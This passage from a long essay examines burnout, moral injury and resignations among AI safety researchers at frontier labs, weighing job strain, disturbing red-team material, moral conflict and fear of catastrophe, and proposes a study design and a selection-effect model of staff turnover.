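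The order of the survey results also suggests that the thought of human extinction is not the main source of distress. If it were, fear of death might be near the top of the list, but it came last of the nine published problems. The top two, difficulty switching off and impostor syndrome, are common among ambitious people in many professions. This is only suggestive, since people can be distressed about what may happen to their children or to humanity without fearing their own death.

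### The comparison with academia

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the figures for people in AI safety are much like those for young academics, who also compete for status and work long hours. The commenter used a GPT model to find the comparisons.

| Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|
| 68% had difficulty switching off from work | 78% of PhD students put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
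| 60% reported impostor syndrome | 42% of PhD students had frequent impostor thoughts |
| 54% reported anxiety or worry | 39.3% of postdocs reported symptoms of an anxiety disorder; 17% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
| 32% reported loneliness or isolation | 24% of doctoral researchers were severely or very severely lonely, during the COVID-19 pandemic |
| 29% reported hopelessness or depression | 26.5% of postdocs reported symptoms of depression; 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
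| 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns |

The commenter accepted that moral burden and fear of catastrophe probably explain some of the distress, but argued that people in AI safety have a motive to believe this explanation, because it is more flattering than blaming poor boundaries and perfectionism. If those ordinary problems are the cause, the commenter added, the field could borrow remedies that other professions have tried.

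None of the rows in the table compares equivalent measures. Ranking work–life balance among one's top five concerns is different from being unable to stop thinking about work in the evening, and meeting a clinical threshold for anxiety requires much more than ticking "anxiety or worry" on a list. The academic samples ranged from 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin to 15,626 PhD students in a meta-analysis of nine studies. The table therefore cannot show how distress among AI safety researchers compares with distress among academics. It does show that percentages of this size also occur in academia, where hardly anyone expects their work to cause a global catastrophe.

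Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison. Young academics are distressed partly because they have low pay, insecure jobs and too many rivals, whereas AI safety has plenty of money. If AI safety researchers are just as anxious and lonely without those pressures, something else must be affecting them, and constantly thinking about catastrophe is an obvious candidate.

Bene, a third forum user, answered that many people in AI safety do have those pressures. One estimate put the number of full-time jobs at AI safety organisations at about 1,100 in 2025. Another projected 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships in 2026, many of them lasting only a few months. As Bene noted, the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts existing jobs and the second counts places offered over a year, but they suggest that temporary work is a large part of the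 field. MATS, a well-known fellowship programme, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 but has more recently accepted only 4 to 7%. In one group of 18 former fellows, three (about 17%) were unemployed five months after their extended fellowship ended.

Bene's answer rebuts the reply as an argument about the whole field, because if AI safety has many of academia's ordinary stresses, similar levels of distress are no evidence of a special burden. But it applies best to people trying to enter the field. A permanent employee of a frontier lab may have a very large salary and shares worth much more, and people like Pham and Dabre complained of pressure rather than job insecurity. They would be better compared with surgeons, corporate lawyers or investment bankers, who are also well paid and overworked.

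Both sides of the dispute also treat the job and the danger as rival explanations, when one may cause the other. Another commenter pointed out that stress and motivation in AI safety have a common source, since people work so hard because they think the stakes are so high. For example, a colleague of Mara's who believes the world has three years to make AI safe might cancel her holidays, work every weekend and burn out after eighteen months. A doctor would be right to diagnose overwork, but the colleague would have taken her holidays if she had thought AI was harmless.

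### Disturbing material

Some AI workers have to read or look at terrible things. Red-teamers test a system by trying to make it behave harmfully, and may spend the day coaxing a model into describing child abuse or encouraging a user to attempt suicide. Someone has to read the answers to see whether the test worked. Unlike people who only review other people's posts, red-teamers may also have to think like an abuser for hours to write convincing requests.

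This work could plausibly cause intrusive images, nightmares and avoidance, which are symptoms of trauma more than of burnout. The risk does not depend on beliefs about the future of AI. A tester who thinks talk of catastrophe is nonsense could have the same nightmares as one who expects it next year, while a researcher who believes in the catastrophe but spends her days reading code would not have this exposure.

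Testers can also be disturbed by what a result implies. Suppose a tester finds that a model gives competent help with making a dangerous virus. The text might be as dry as a laboratory manual, but she lies awake because of what somebody could do with it. Her distress is a form of fear, yet a questionnaire that asked only whether she had seen "disturbing outputs" would record it as exposure to upsetting content. It would be easy to confuse the two at a body like the AI Security Institute, where testing is a large part of the job.

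Little evidence suggests that disturbing content explains the distress described so far. Pham, Dabre and Weng all blamed pressure or workload. In Greenberg's survey, the animal welfare workers may have been the most likely to see gruesome material, since some of them watch footage from farms and slaughterhouses. However, disturbing content could be the main cause of distress among the small number of people who test models for violent or sexual content, and an average across the field would not show this.

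### When ethical work loses the argument

Moral conflict is the explanation closest to moral injury. The oldest evidence for it in AI companies comes from responsible-AI teams, which look for harms such as bias in a company's products. *Responsible AI has a burnout problem* (Heikkilä, 2022) reports that Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team, began having what she described as regular breakdowns after two years at the company. A therapist helped her recognise that she was burnt out, and she took medical leave. Abhishek Gupta, the founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, told Heikkilä that burnout was becoming more common in such teams.

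People in these jobs are unusually likely to face what Jameton called moral distress, because their employer pays them to say what is right but other managers decide whether to act on it. Losing an argument about a launch date can be harder on an ethicist than on a product manager, because the ethicist may believe that people will get hurt and may have lent her name to the product by reviewing it. In a survey of health workers by Scoglio and colleagues, conflict between the demands of a role was associated with moral injury, so the ethicist's position probably has some effect.

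But moral conflict may not have caused Mitchell's breakdowns, because responsible-AI teams can also be small and overworked. She addressed moral conflict more explicitly in *Mother Jones* in 2026, saying that for some people, the ability to feel harm to others makes it impossible to go on with work that is "complicit in harming those others", while it affects other people less. Mitchell has long experience in the industry, but this is an observation about colleagues, not a measurement. If she is right, a survey of current lab staff would miss many of those with the worst moral conflicts, because they would already have left.

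Events that could cause a moral injury do happen at frontier labs. *The AI Industry's Moment of Gloom, Doom, and Profit* describes two from early 2026. In February, Anthropic decided to drop the core of its safety policy, a promise to advance only AI systems it could guarantee were safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". This is very close to what happened to Mara. Some employees may have felt betrayed, while others may have agreed with Kaplan that keeping the promise would only have handed the lead to less careful companies.

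In the other case, OpenAI had agreed to let the US military use its products for any lawful purpose, and staff objected that the wording was too vague. Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted in a memo that the company had rushed the change. According to a CNBC report cited in the article, he also told employees that they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, but added, "You don't get to weigh in on that." An employee who heard this and thought the work was wrong would be in almost exactly the position of Jameton's nurses. But the objection would concern a war already under way, not AI escaping human control, so even a proven case of moral distress at an AI lab might not come from the catastrophic danger.

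Such an event may also leave most people with few symptoms, as the events studied by Griffin and colleagues did. There is no good reason to assume that a broken safety policy would do more damage than what those veterans, health workers and first responders went through.

Greenberg's figure for guilt cannot settle the matter because it may combine different kinds of guilt. One respondent may have felt guilty about taking Sunday off, another about having done too little to prevent a catastrophe, and a third about having helped to train a dangerous model. The third is a clear candidate for moral injury. The second is harder to classify, since failing to prevent a wrong can be morally injurious, but someone trying to prevent a catastrophe can always think of something more they could have done. A standard questionnaire might not separate these cases either, since a tired AI safety researcher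 could strongly agree after an ordinary week that they should have done more. Asking people to describe a specific event first, as Griffin and colleagues did, would help to tell them apart.

### A study that could tell the causes apart

These explanations make different predictions about who will be distressed and when they will recover. Plain fear of a catastrophe, like the fear that keeps Mara's sister awake, needs its own row.

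| Main cause | Who should be most distressed | What should bring relief |
|---|---|---|
| Job strain | People with the longest hours or the least secure contracts, whatever they think of AI | Rest, a lighter workload or a permanent job |
| Disturbing material | Testers who see the most of it, whatever they think of AI | A transfer to other work |
| Moral conflict | People who took part in something they believe was wrong, or tried and failed to stop it | A reversed decision or a chance to make amends, more than rest |
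| Fear of catastrophe | People who think it most likely, including those who work elsewhere | Good evidence that the danger is smaller |

One anonymous survey of lab staff would not be enough to test these predictions, even if everyone responded. If people who expected a catastrophe turned out to be more depressed, that expectation might be the cause, or they might expect the worst because they were already depressed. Greenberg said he had been a worrier all his life, well before he thought about AI. People like that may be more likely to take up work on existential risk, in which case their anxiety would predate the work.

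A better study would recruit people when they accepted a job and follow them for several years, including after they left. It would include staff from frontier labs, outside safety institutes, and ordinary software companies with equally long hours. At the start, investigators would record each person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe and any history of anxiety or depression. Every few months they would ask about working hours, job security, exposure to disturbing material, and specific occasions when the person had acted against their conscience or an employer had overruled it. They would measure burnout, trauma symptoms, depression and moral injury separately, so that a high score on one would not be taken as evidence of the others.

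Researchers usually adjust for working hours when they want to know whether something else causes burnout. But if the belief in catastrophe leads people like Mara's colleague to work every weekend, adjusting for hours would remove part of the belief's effect and make the belief look less harmful than it is. The analysis should therefore report both the total effect and the effect that remains after the adjustment. Recording the belief before the long hours began would also help, because exhausted people may start to justify their workload by saying that the stakes are enormous.

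An employer could randomly assign some working conditions, though not beliefs about extinction. A lab that wanted to reduce hours after a launch could start with a randomly chosen half of its teams and include the rest two months later. If exhaustion fell by the same amount among people who feared a catastrophe and people who did not, job strain would be the likely cause. If Mara came back rested but still angry about the broken promise, her workload would be a poor explanation for her anger. The lab could also randomize the order in which testers rotate through violent material.

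Decisions such as Anthropic's could serve as natural experiments if researchers had already been collecting data on staff. They could compare staff at that company before and after the change with staff at other labs over the same months. If loss of trust rose only at that company and working hours stayed the same, that would point to moral conflict. A rise at every lab at once would suggest a common cause, such as a frightening new model.

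The study would also need many more people than Greenberg had. It would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between burnout rates of 59% and 45%. Comparing average scores instead of yes-or-no answers would reduce that number somewhat. Four groups of 200 would total 800 people, which is a lot for a field with perhaps 1,100 full-time jobs at its specialist organisations, though the study would need fewer people from those organisations if the labs took part.

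Staff would also have to trust whoever ran the study. In a red team of six, a manager could easily work out which member had reported acting against their conscience in the week of a launch. Outside researchers would have to keep the answers from the employer and publish results only for larger groups. The lab would have to agree to this before it knew what its staff would say.

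## Why do some stay in work they think could be catastrophic, and why do others leave?

Some people at frontier AI labs keep building technology they think could kill everyone. In September 2026 Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports both statements. Marks thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Employees need their own reasons to stay, because they can resign without closing the company.

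### What people say about staying

Jasmine Sun, a writer who studies the culture of the AI industry, talked to researchers at frontier labs for about an hour each and asked how they could build something they feared. She described their answers in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded on 4 June 2026. The more common answer was that the benefits were worth the risk, because AI would cure diseases, make goods cheap and free people from dull work. Many also thought that somebody would build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, whether or not they helped. Sun summed this up as "If I don't do it, they're going to do it." Such people might add that they could make the technology safer by being involved, and that they might as well get a share of the money. The conversations were off the record and some of the researchers were Sun's friends, so her sense of which answers are common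 is only an impression.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith rejects the argument that the benefits of superintelligence justify trying to build it now. He joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, although he thinks there is at least a 10% chance that this technology will destroy humanity's future. He thinks that even a selfish person would probably do better to delay superintelligence by a few years, until researchers know more about making it safe, and still get the benefits afterwards. This argument is more convincing for a healthy thirty-year-old than for a terminally ill person who would die during the delay. Carlsmith concludes that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may otherwise build it.

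He also thinks a frontier lab can do some useful things better than outsiders, such as studying dangerous behaviour in the most capable models and supporting regulation with the credibility of an industry leader. But he is wary of counting on Anthropic to do them when the cost to its business would be high, which is when they would matter most.

Shaya Zarkesh's *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) gives some support to that worry. Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and quit in about August 2026, disturbed by how hard it seemed to justify any decision that might make the company fall behind. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with making sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers to safety work. Worried employees may have helped bring about those decisions, but it is hard to know whether any one employee made a difference.

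Pay is also a strong reason to stay, though people may be less willing to give it in public. Sun mentioned $100 million packages for researchers that labs poach from one another. She also said that many young workers in Silicon Valley fear a "permanent underclass" of people who own no part of AI and will have no economic power once machines do most of the work. A friend of hers at Berkeley estimated that about half of her PhD cohort had graduated early for jobs at AI labs. For people who expect such an underclass, shares in a lab are a way to protect their children as well as to get rich, so fear of what AI will do can be a reason to join the companies that build it.

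Leaving early can be expensive, because employees usually have to stay for a set period before they own their shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before he would have owned his, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Leaving can also mean losing good colleagues. Zarkesh still describes the people at Anthropic as "incredibly intelligent, well-intentioned", and most people would find it harder to leave such colleagues than cynical ones.

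### Would someone else do it?

An example with invented numbers makes it easier to judge the argument that someone else would do the work. Suppose Mara's work affects the chance of a catastrophe in two ways. She removes 30 millionths of risk by insisting on tests and finding faults, but adds 50 millionths by helping her lab build powerful models sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to control them. If she left and nobody replaced her, the risk would fall by 20 millionths, so she should go.

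But if Mara left, the lab would probably hire someone else, so the effect of her staying is only the difference between what she and her successor would do.

| What her successor would provide | Risk Mara adds by staying | Risk Mara removes by staying | Net effect of staying |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing (no successor) | 50 | 30 | 20 more |
| 90% of her speed and 90% of her safety work | 5 | 3 | 2 more |
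| 90% of her speed and 20% of her safety work | 5 | 24 | 19 less |
| 50% of her speed and 20% of her safety work | 25 | 24 | 1 more |

If Mara's successor would be much like her, the harm and the good that result from her staying shrink in the same proportion. Her choice then matters less, but leaving is still slightly better. Being replaceable therefore can't by itself turn a harmful job into a useful one. Staying is better only in the third row, where the successor would be nearly as fast as Mara and much less careful. If the successor would do a fifth of Mara's safety work, staying reduces the risk only if the successor would also be more than 52% as fast as her.

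Some evidence suggests that careful people are hard to replace. OpenAI once had a "Superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that after both of the team's leaders resigned in May 2024, the company dissolved it and folded it into broader research efforts. Someone in Mara's position could take this as a warning about what happens when safety staff leave. She could also conclude that staying had not given even the company's chief scientist, one of the two leaders, enough influence to make the team secure.

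The very large pay packages at some labs are evidence against the argument that quitting changes little because someone else would do the same work. Labs offer them because very few people can do the work, so a star researcher's successor would probably be slower. The argument is more plausible for an ordinary engineer, whom a lab can replace within weeks. Someone who believes that any competent person could do her technical work, but that few would be as careful, has picked the two beliefs that best support staying. Both could be true, and she might test them by looking at what happened after a colleague in a similar job left.

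The table also assumes that Mara would do nothing useful after leaving. If she could remove 15 millionths of risk at an outside safety institute, then in the third row the advantage of staying would shrink from 19 millionths to 4. If she could remove 25, she should leave. Carlsmith makes a similar point that anyone imagining a world without Anthropic has to include what its staff would be doing instead.

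Whole companies use the same argument, but it is harder for them to defend because their rivals react to what they do. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the technology and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. If that is right, Anthropic helped create part of the danger from rivals that it cites as a reason to continue. Carlsmith accepts that the race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has a reason to race although all would be better off if none did. He still doesn't think Anthropic should shut down on its own, because some competitors say they will press ahead whatever anyone else does, but he would support an enforced agreement that stopped everyone. Much of the disagreement is about how rivals would behave, and Zarkesh found it harder to assume the worst of them as more came to share Anthropic's concerns.

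A researcher who correctly calculates that staying reduces the danger may have a good reason to stay, but can still suffer moral injury from the work. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who badly needs a job and can get one at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a chemist who will pursue the research more eagerly. Williams thought that George should plainly accept if only the consequences counted, but that this reasoning left out his special responsibility for what he himself does. Similarly, Mara could be right that her presence makes a catastrophe less likely and still be ashamed of the release notes she wrote in March.

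### When a reason becomes an excuse

The Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura studied how ordinary people take part in harm without condemning themselves. He called this moral disengagement and described eight mechanisms behind it. The statements in the table are invented, except for one. Sun heard someone at an AI conference worry that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge in the future, though she stressed that such views were uncommon.

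| Mechanism | What someone at a lab might say | What would make it a sound reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | "We are going to cure cancer." | The cure depends on moving this fast |
| Euphemistic labelling | "The model has two open items." | Everyone knows this means two failed safety tests |
| Advantageous comparison | "Our rivals are much worse." | They are, and her work makes them less likely to win |
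| Displacement of responsibility | "The leaders decided to launch." | She objected and could not stop it |
| Diffusion of responsibility | "I'm one of two thousand people here." | Her own part really makes no difference |
| Ignoring or distorting the consequences | "Nobody has been hurt." | She has looked properly for harm and for near misses |
| Dehumanisation | "Why should the monkeys be in charge?" | Nothing obvious |
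| Blaming the victim | "People who misuse it have only themselves to blame." | The lab could not have foreseen or prevented the misuse |

Almost any of these statements could be true. Bandura was describing how a thought relieves guilt, whether or not the thought is correct. A researcher may have excellent evidence that her lab's rivals are reckless, yet repeat this to herself mainly because it eases her guilt.

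Some of the evidence for these mechanisms comes from laboratory experiments. In one, published by Bandura and two colleagues in 1975, participants gave what they believed were stronger electric shocks when they shared responsibility with others or had overheard someone describe the victims as like animals. Their situation was very different from that of an engineer who has had months to think about her employer, and the experiment cannot show how common disengagement is at AI labs.

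A related idea, cognitive dissonance, explains why people might want such thoughts. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that holding two beliefs that clash is unpleasant, and that people change whichever is easier. A researcher may believe that she is a good person and also that her work could help kill everyone. She can relieve the discomfort by resigning, by deciding that the danger is small, or by finding a reason to believe her work does more good than harm.

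In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and a colleague had students spend an hour on a boring task, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. When later asked for their real opinion on a scale from −5 to +5, the students paid $1 rated the task 1.35 on average, while those paid $20 rated it −0.05. The $20 was an obvious reason to lie. Festinger's interpretation was that the students paid $1 had little excuse for lying, so they persuaded themselves that the task had been interesting.

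If the same thing happens at AI labs, researchers who took the job for altruistic reasons have the most need to believe that their lab is saving the world, and those who openly work for the money have the least. Zarkesh describes something like this, writing that people whose identity rests on altruism find it "extraordinarily uncomfortable" to consider that their work may be harmful. Zarkesh adds that a lab that justifies its speed by distrusting its rivals has an incentive to keep distrusting them. Zarkesh began to have doubts about Anthropic while working there, but saw the full extent of the "motivated reasoning" only after leaving.

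There are two reasons to be cautious about using cognitive dissonance to explain why people stay. The theory predicts that people change their attitudes more when they freely choose to argue against them, but a large replication published in 2024 did not find this effect. People who leave also have dissonance to resolve, because someone who has given up a fortune and a circle of friends has a strong motive to conclude that the job was harmful.

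Marks and Hubinger are clearly still afraid, though the theory might also lead us to expect lab staff to talk themselves out of their fear. People who stay afraid need some other belief to make the work acceptable, and distrust of rivals would do that.

One way to tell a reason from an excuse is to ask in advance what would make it no longer valid. Before starting at Anthropic, Carlsmith published his views on its dangers and wrote that he would have a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing in public as he wished. He also planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably resign or see the company's shares fall, but admitted that some risk of bias would remain. An Anthropic employee who commented on the essay said that owning shares had hardly affected their decisions, and that a person's social and professional surroundings distort judgment far more. Another reader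 replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. That is a fair point, and it is why a condition written down beforehand is more useful than later introspection.

Mara could have written in January that she would leave if her lab released a model that had failed its safety tests. If she decided in April that the condition no longer applied, she would have reason to distrust that decision. It might be justified, since circumstances do change, but her lab's leaders presumably also had reasons when they rewrote their promise.

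Devitt (2022), writing about soldiers who work with AI systems, treats moral disengagement and moral injury as opposite failures. Disengaged operators don't feel responsible for the harm, while morally injured operators feel more responsible than is reasonable for one part of a system of commanders and machines. A healthy sense of responsibility lies between the two and depends on what the person knew, how free they were to decide and whether they could act.

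Mara knew about the failed tests and could have refused to write release notes that left them out, but she had no power to delay the launch. She would be disengaged if she blamed her leaders for the notes, and she would be taking on too much if she blamed herself for the launch. Either failure could keep someone in a job, because a disengaged researcher sees no reason to leave, and one who thinks everything depends on her may feel unable to leave even when she is exhausted. The scheme does not cover the moral injury of people like Shay's patients, who suffered from what their leaders had done, or of people who feel exactly as guilty as they should.

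### Who left, and what they said

The best-known departures have had quite different causes. The table sorts some of them by the reason each person gave. Several are from CNN's account of a series of departures in February 2026.

| Person | Departure | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Hieu Pham | OpenAI, February 2026 | Strain: burnout |
| Lilian Weng | Thinking Machines Lab, July 2026 | Strain: workload and health |
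| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Moral conflict: "deep reservations" about the company's advertising strategy |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Strategy: the company's core priorities |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Anthropic, about August 2026 | Strategy, in part: doubt that the company made the world better off |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Mixed: integrity, the state of the world and a wish to write |
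| Two xAI co-founders | xAI, February 2026 | Unclear at the time |

Leike's departure from OpenAI is the clearest case of a disagreement over strategy. He led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities before reaching what he called a breaking point. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". But Sutskever, who had announced his own exit earlier the same week, said he was confident that OpenAI would build AI that was safe and beneficial.

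According to Goldman and Kahn, Leike told the staff who remained that they could change the company's culture and that he was counting on them. He stayed in the field himself, joining Anthropic later that month to do similar work.

Sharma is harder to classify. He led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, though the company told CNN that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its wider safeguards. News reports focused on his warning that "the world is in peril". In the full letter, published as *Why I Left Anthropic*, he attributes the peril to "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI is only one. He also writes that he had achieved what he wanted at the company, hoped to study poetry, and wanted to contribute in a way that felt "fully in my integrity".

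Sharma gave some indication of why he was leaving, although CNN reported that he had not said why. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and at Anthropic, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". This sounds like moral conflict, but he doesn't accuse the company of any particular wrong, and he says confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing two internal documents in which he wrote more about the pressures. Without knowing what he was asked to set aside, if anything, we can't tell whether he experienced moral distress in Jameton's sense.

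Other cases do not fit these categories neatly. Shortly before he announced his burnout, Pham had written that he could "finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing", according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*. The xAI co-founders left during a reorganisation that Elon Musk said had "required parting ways with some people", so some of them may have had no choice. OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a pornographic mode for ChatGPT, so her departure is not evidence of why people choose to leave. The company cited alleged discrimination, which she denies, and says her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal.

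A stated reason may also be incomplete or false, like the one Rotblat had to give at Los Alamos. Zarkesh became more convinced of some criticisms during three months of conversations after quitting, so the letter may explain the reasons more clearly than Zarkesh could have on the last day at work.

### Headlines and rates

These cases cannot show how often worried people leave. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements from frontier labs between 2023 and September 2026, but that count covers only events that attracted attention. Someone who leaves because of the danger has a reason to announce it, while someone who leaves for a better salary or a shorter commute usually does not. The rate also depends on the size of the group, since twelve resignations would be 0.2% of a company of 6,000 people but 30% of a safety team of 40.

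Many more worried people have stayed. Fortune reported that more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, while Nolan puts the number above 1,300. Axios reported in February that most people at these companies were still optimistic about steering the technology without serious harm to society. In Greenberg's survey, 45% had considered cutting back or leaving, but that figure doesn't show how many left.

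Zarkesh writes that few people leave Anthropic, and 2025 estimates by the venture capital firm SignalFire are consistent with this. They suggest that 80% of the people Anthropic hired were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people left at a constant rate, Anthropic lost about 11% of its new staff a year and OpenAI about 18%. The figures cover all kinds of employee, predate the events of 2026 and don't include people's reasons for staying or leaving.

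Safety teams can lose people much faster than the company as a whole. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the safety of highly capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This is one person's estimate for an unusually turbulent period, when OpenAI broke up its main safety team, and some of the 14 may have moved to other work inside the company. Still, a loss of nearly half is far above the company's normal turnover, and a company-wide average wouldn't show it.

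### How departures change the people who remain

If worried people leave a lab faster than others, the share of employees who are worried can fall without anybody changing their mind. Suppose 40 of a lab's 100 employees are very worried about a catastrophe, and each year 30% of them leave, compared with 10% of everyone else. If the lab hires nobody, the very worried share falls from 40% to about 34% after one year.

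| | Very worried | Everyone else | Share very worried |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| After one year | 28 | 54 | 34% |
| After two years | 19.6 | 48.6 | 29% |

Average distress among a lab's staff could fall in the same way that it may have fallen among the more experienced climate researchers in Chile. A manager who surveyed the staff twice, two years apart, might conclude that the lab's safety work had reassured people.

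Overall turnover would not reveal the problem. This imaginary lab loses about 32% of its staff in two years, close to SignalFire's figure for OpenAI. It would lose just as many if worried and unworried staff both left at about 17% a year, but the worried share would stay at 40%. To detect the problem, someone would need to know how worried people were before they left.

Hiring can slow the change or reverse it. Suppose the lab fills its 32 vacancies at the end of the second year. If 40% of the new people are very worried, the same share as among the original staff, the worried share of the whole lab recovers only to 32%. It would return to 40% if 64% of the new people were very worried, and reach 45% if 80% were. Hiring matters even more if the lab grows. If it doubled to 200 people and half of the recruits were very worried, the share would be about 43% despite the departures.

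Real hiring may be pushing labs in different directions. The people Sun described, who join to escape a permanent underclass, may care more about their share of the profits than about extinction. But Carlsmith joined Anthropic while putting the probability of catastrophe in the double digits, and he acknowledged a concern that it was already absorbing too much of the talent in AI safety. When someone like Leike moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, the industry has as many worried people as before, but OpenAI has one fewer and Anthropic one more. If many people did this, the more careful lab would become more careful, and the less careful one would lose the people most likely to object. That would be good for safety if the more careful lab stayed in the lead, but bad if the other one overtook it.

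Marks's remark about senior employees seems to conflict with the selection effect. If worried people left faster, those who stayed long enough to become senior should be less worried than newcomers. Perhaps the worried do not leave faster. Senior staff may also see more alarming evidence, or the earliest recruits may have been so worried to begin with that they remain the most concerned group even after some of them left. Marks was giving his impression of the industry, so seniority and concern may be less closely linked than he thinks.

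## When do worried researchers speak up, and what happens when they do?

A researcher who thinks her lab is doing something dangerous can object, whether or not she leaves. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty, their attachment to the organisation, makes them slower to leave and often more willing to complain. When an engineer leaves, managers may not know whether she objected to the lab's safety policy or wanted a shorter commute. They learn much more from complaints, but they can ignore them, especially if they think the person will never leave.

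Hirschman noticed that leaving an organisation works badly when the organisation harms people outside it. Someone who gives up a bad car no longer has to drive it, but a researcher who resigns will still suffer like everyone else if her lab later causes a catastrophe. That gives her a reason to stay and keep objecting. Hirschman thought the same reasoning could trap people, because as an organisation gets worse, its members become more convinced that they must stay to prevent a disaster. One of his examples was the American officials who doubted the Vietnam War and did not resign. President Johnson is said to have greeted one doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". When a critic is known for one objection, colleagues can let him raise it at every meeting and still discount it because they expect it.

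### Silence at work and the price of speaking

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people and found that 85% had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss, though the sample is too small for a reliable percentage. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Others feared damaging a relationship or thought that speaking up would change nothing. These reasons depend little on formal punishment, so Mara's manager could silence her without ever threatening her.

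Staying silent may also be harmful. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) found that burnout was more closely related to how often people withheld concerns than to how often they raised them. But exhausted people may lack the energy to argue, so burnout could be causing the silence.

Estimates of retaliation depend heavily on who was asked. In 2010 the US Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed about 42,000 federal employees. About a third of those who had reported wrongdoing and thought they had been identified said they had suffered threats or reprisals. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees it could name as having exposed a fraud, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their duties significantly changed. The gap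 makes sense, because accusing a company of a huge fraud threatens far more powerful people than an ordinary report in a government office does. Both figures depend on the employees' own views of why they were treated this way. Mara's risk would probably be nearer the lower figure if she used an internal hotline, and nearer the higher one if she went to a newspaper.

The evidence on whistleblowers' health is worrying but limited. *Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers* (van der Velden et al., 2019) studied 27 Dutch whistleblowers. About 85% had severe or very severe problems such as anxiety, depression, distrust or poor sleep, and 48% reached clinical levels, far more than in the general population. The sample may overrepresent bad outcomes, because people whose complaints ended quickly and well would have had little reason to join. The study also can't separate the effects of speaking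 up from those of what the whistleblowers had witnessed or the years of dispute that followed.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and announced it in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Nolan reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he urged other researchers to use the moment "to call for different conditions".

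Coxon's resignation was also a protest, which gave him a large audience but left one fewer critic inside the lab. News reports called him a whistleblower, though the word usually means someone who reveals a particular wrong. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake, and that he objected to private companies making such a decision alone.

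Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people "express fear privately". Axios quoted the passage in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

Three colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct, in the same post that gave his own estimate of more than 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for solving alignment (making AI reliably do what people intend) in a superintelligent system, and was "not clearly on track to" get one. Samuel Marks, posting in a personal capacity, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

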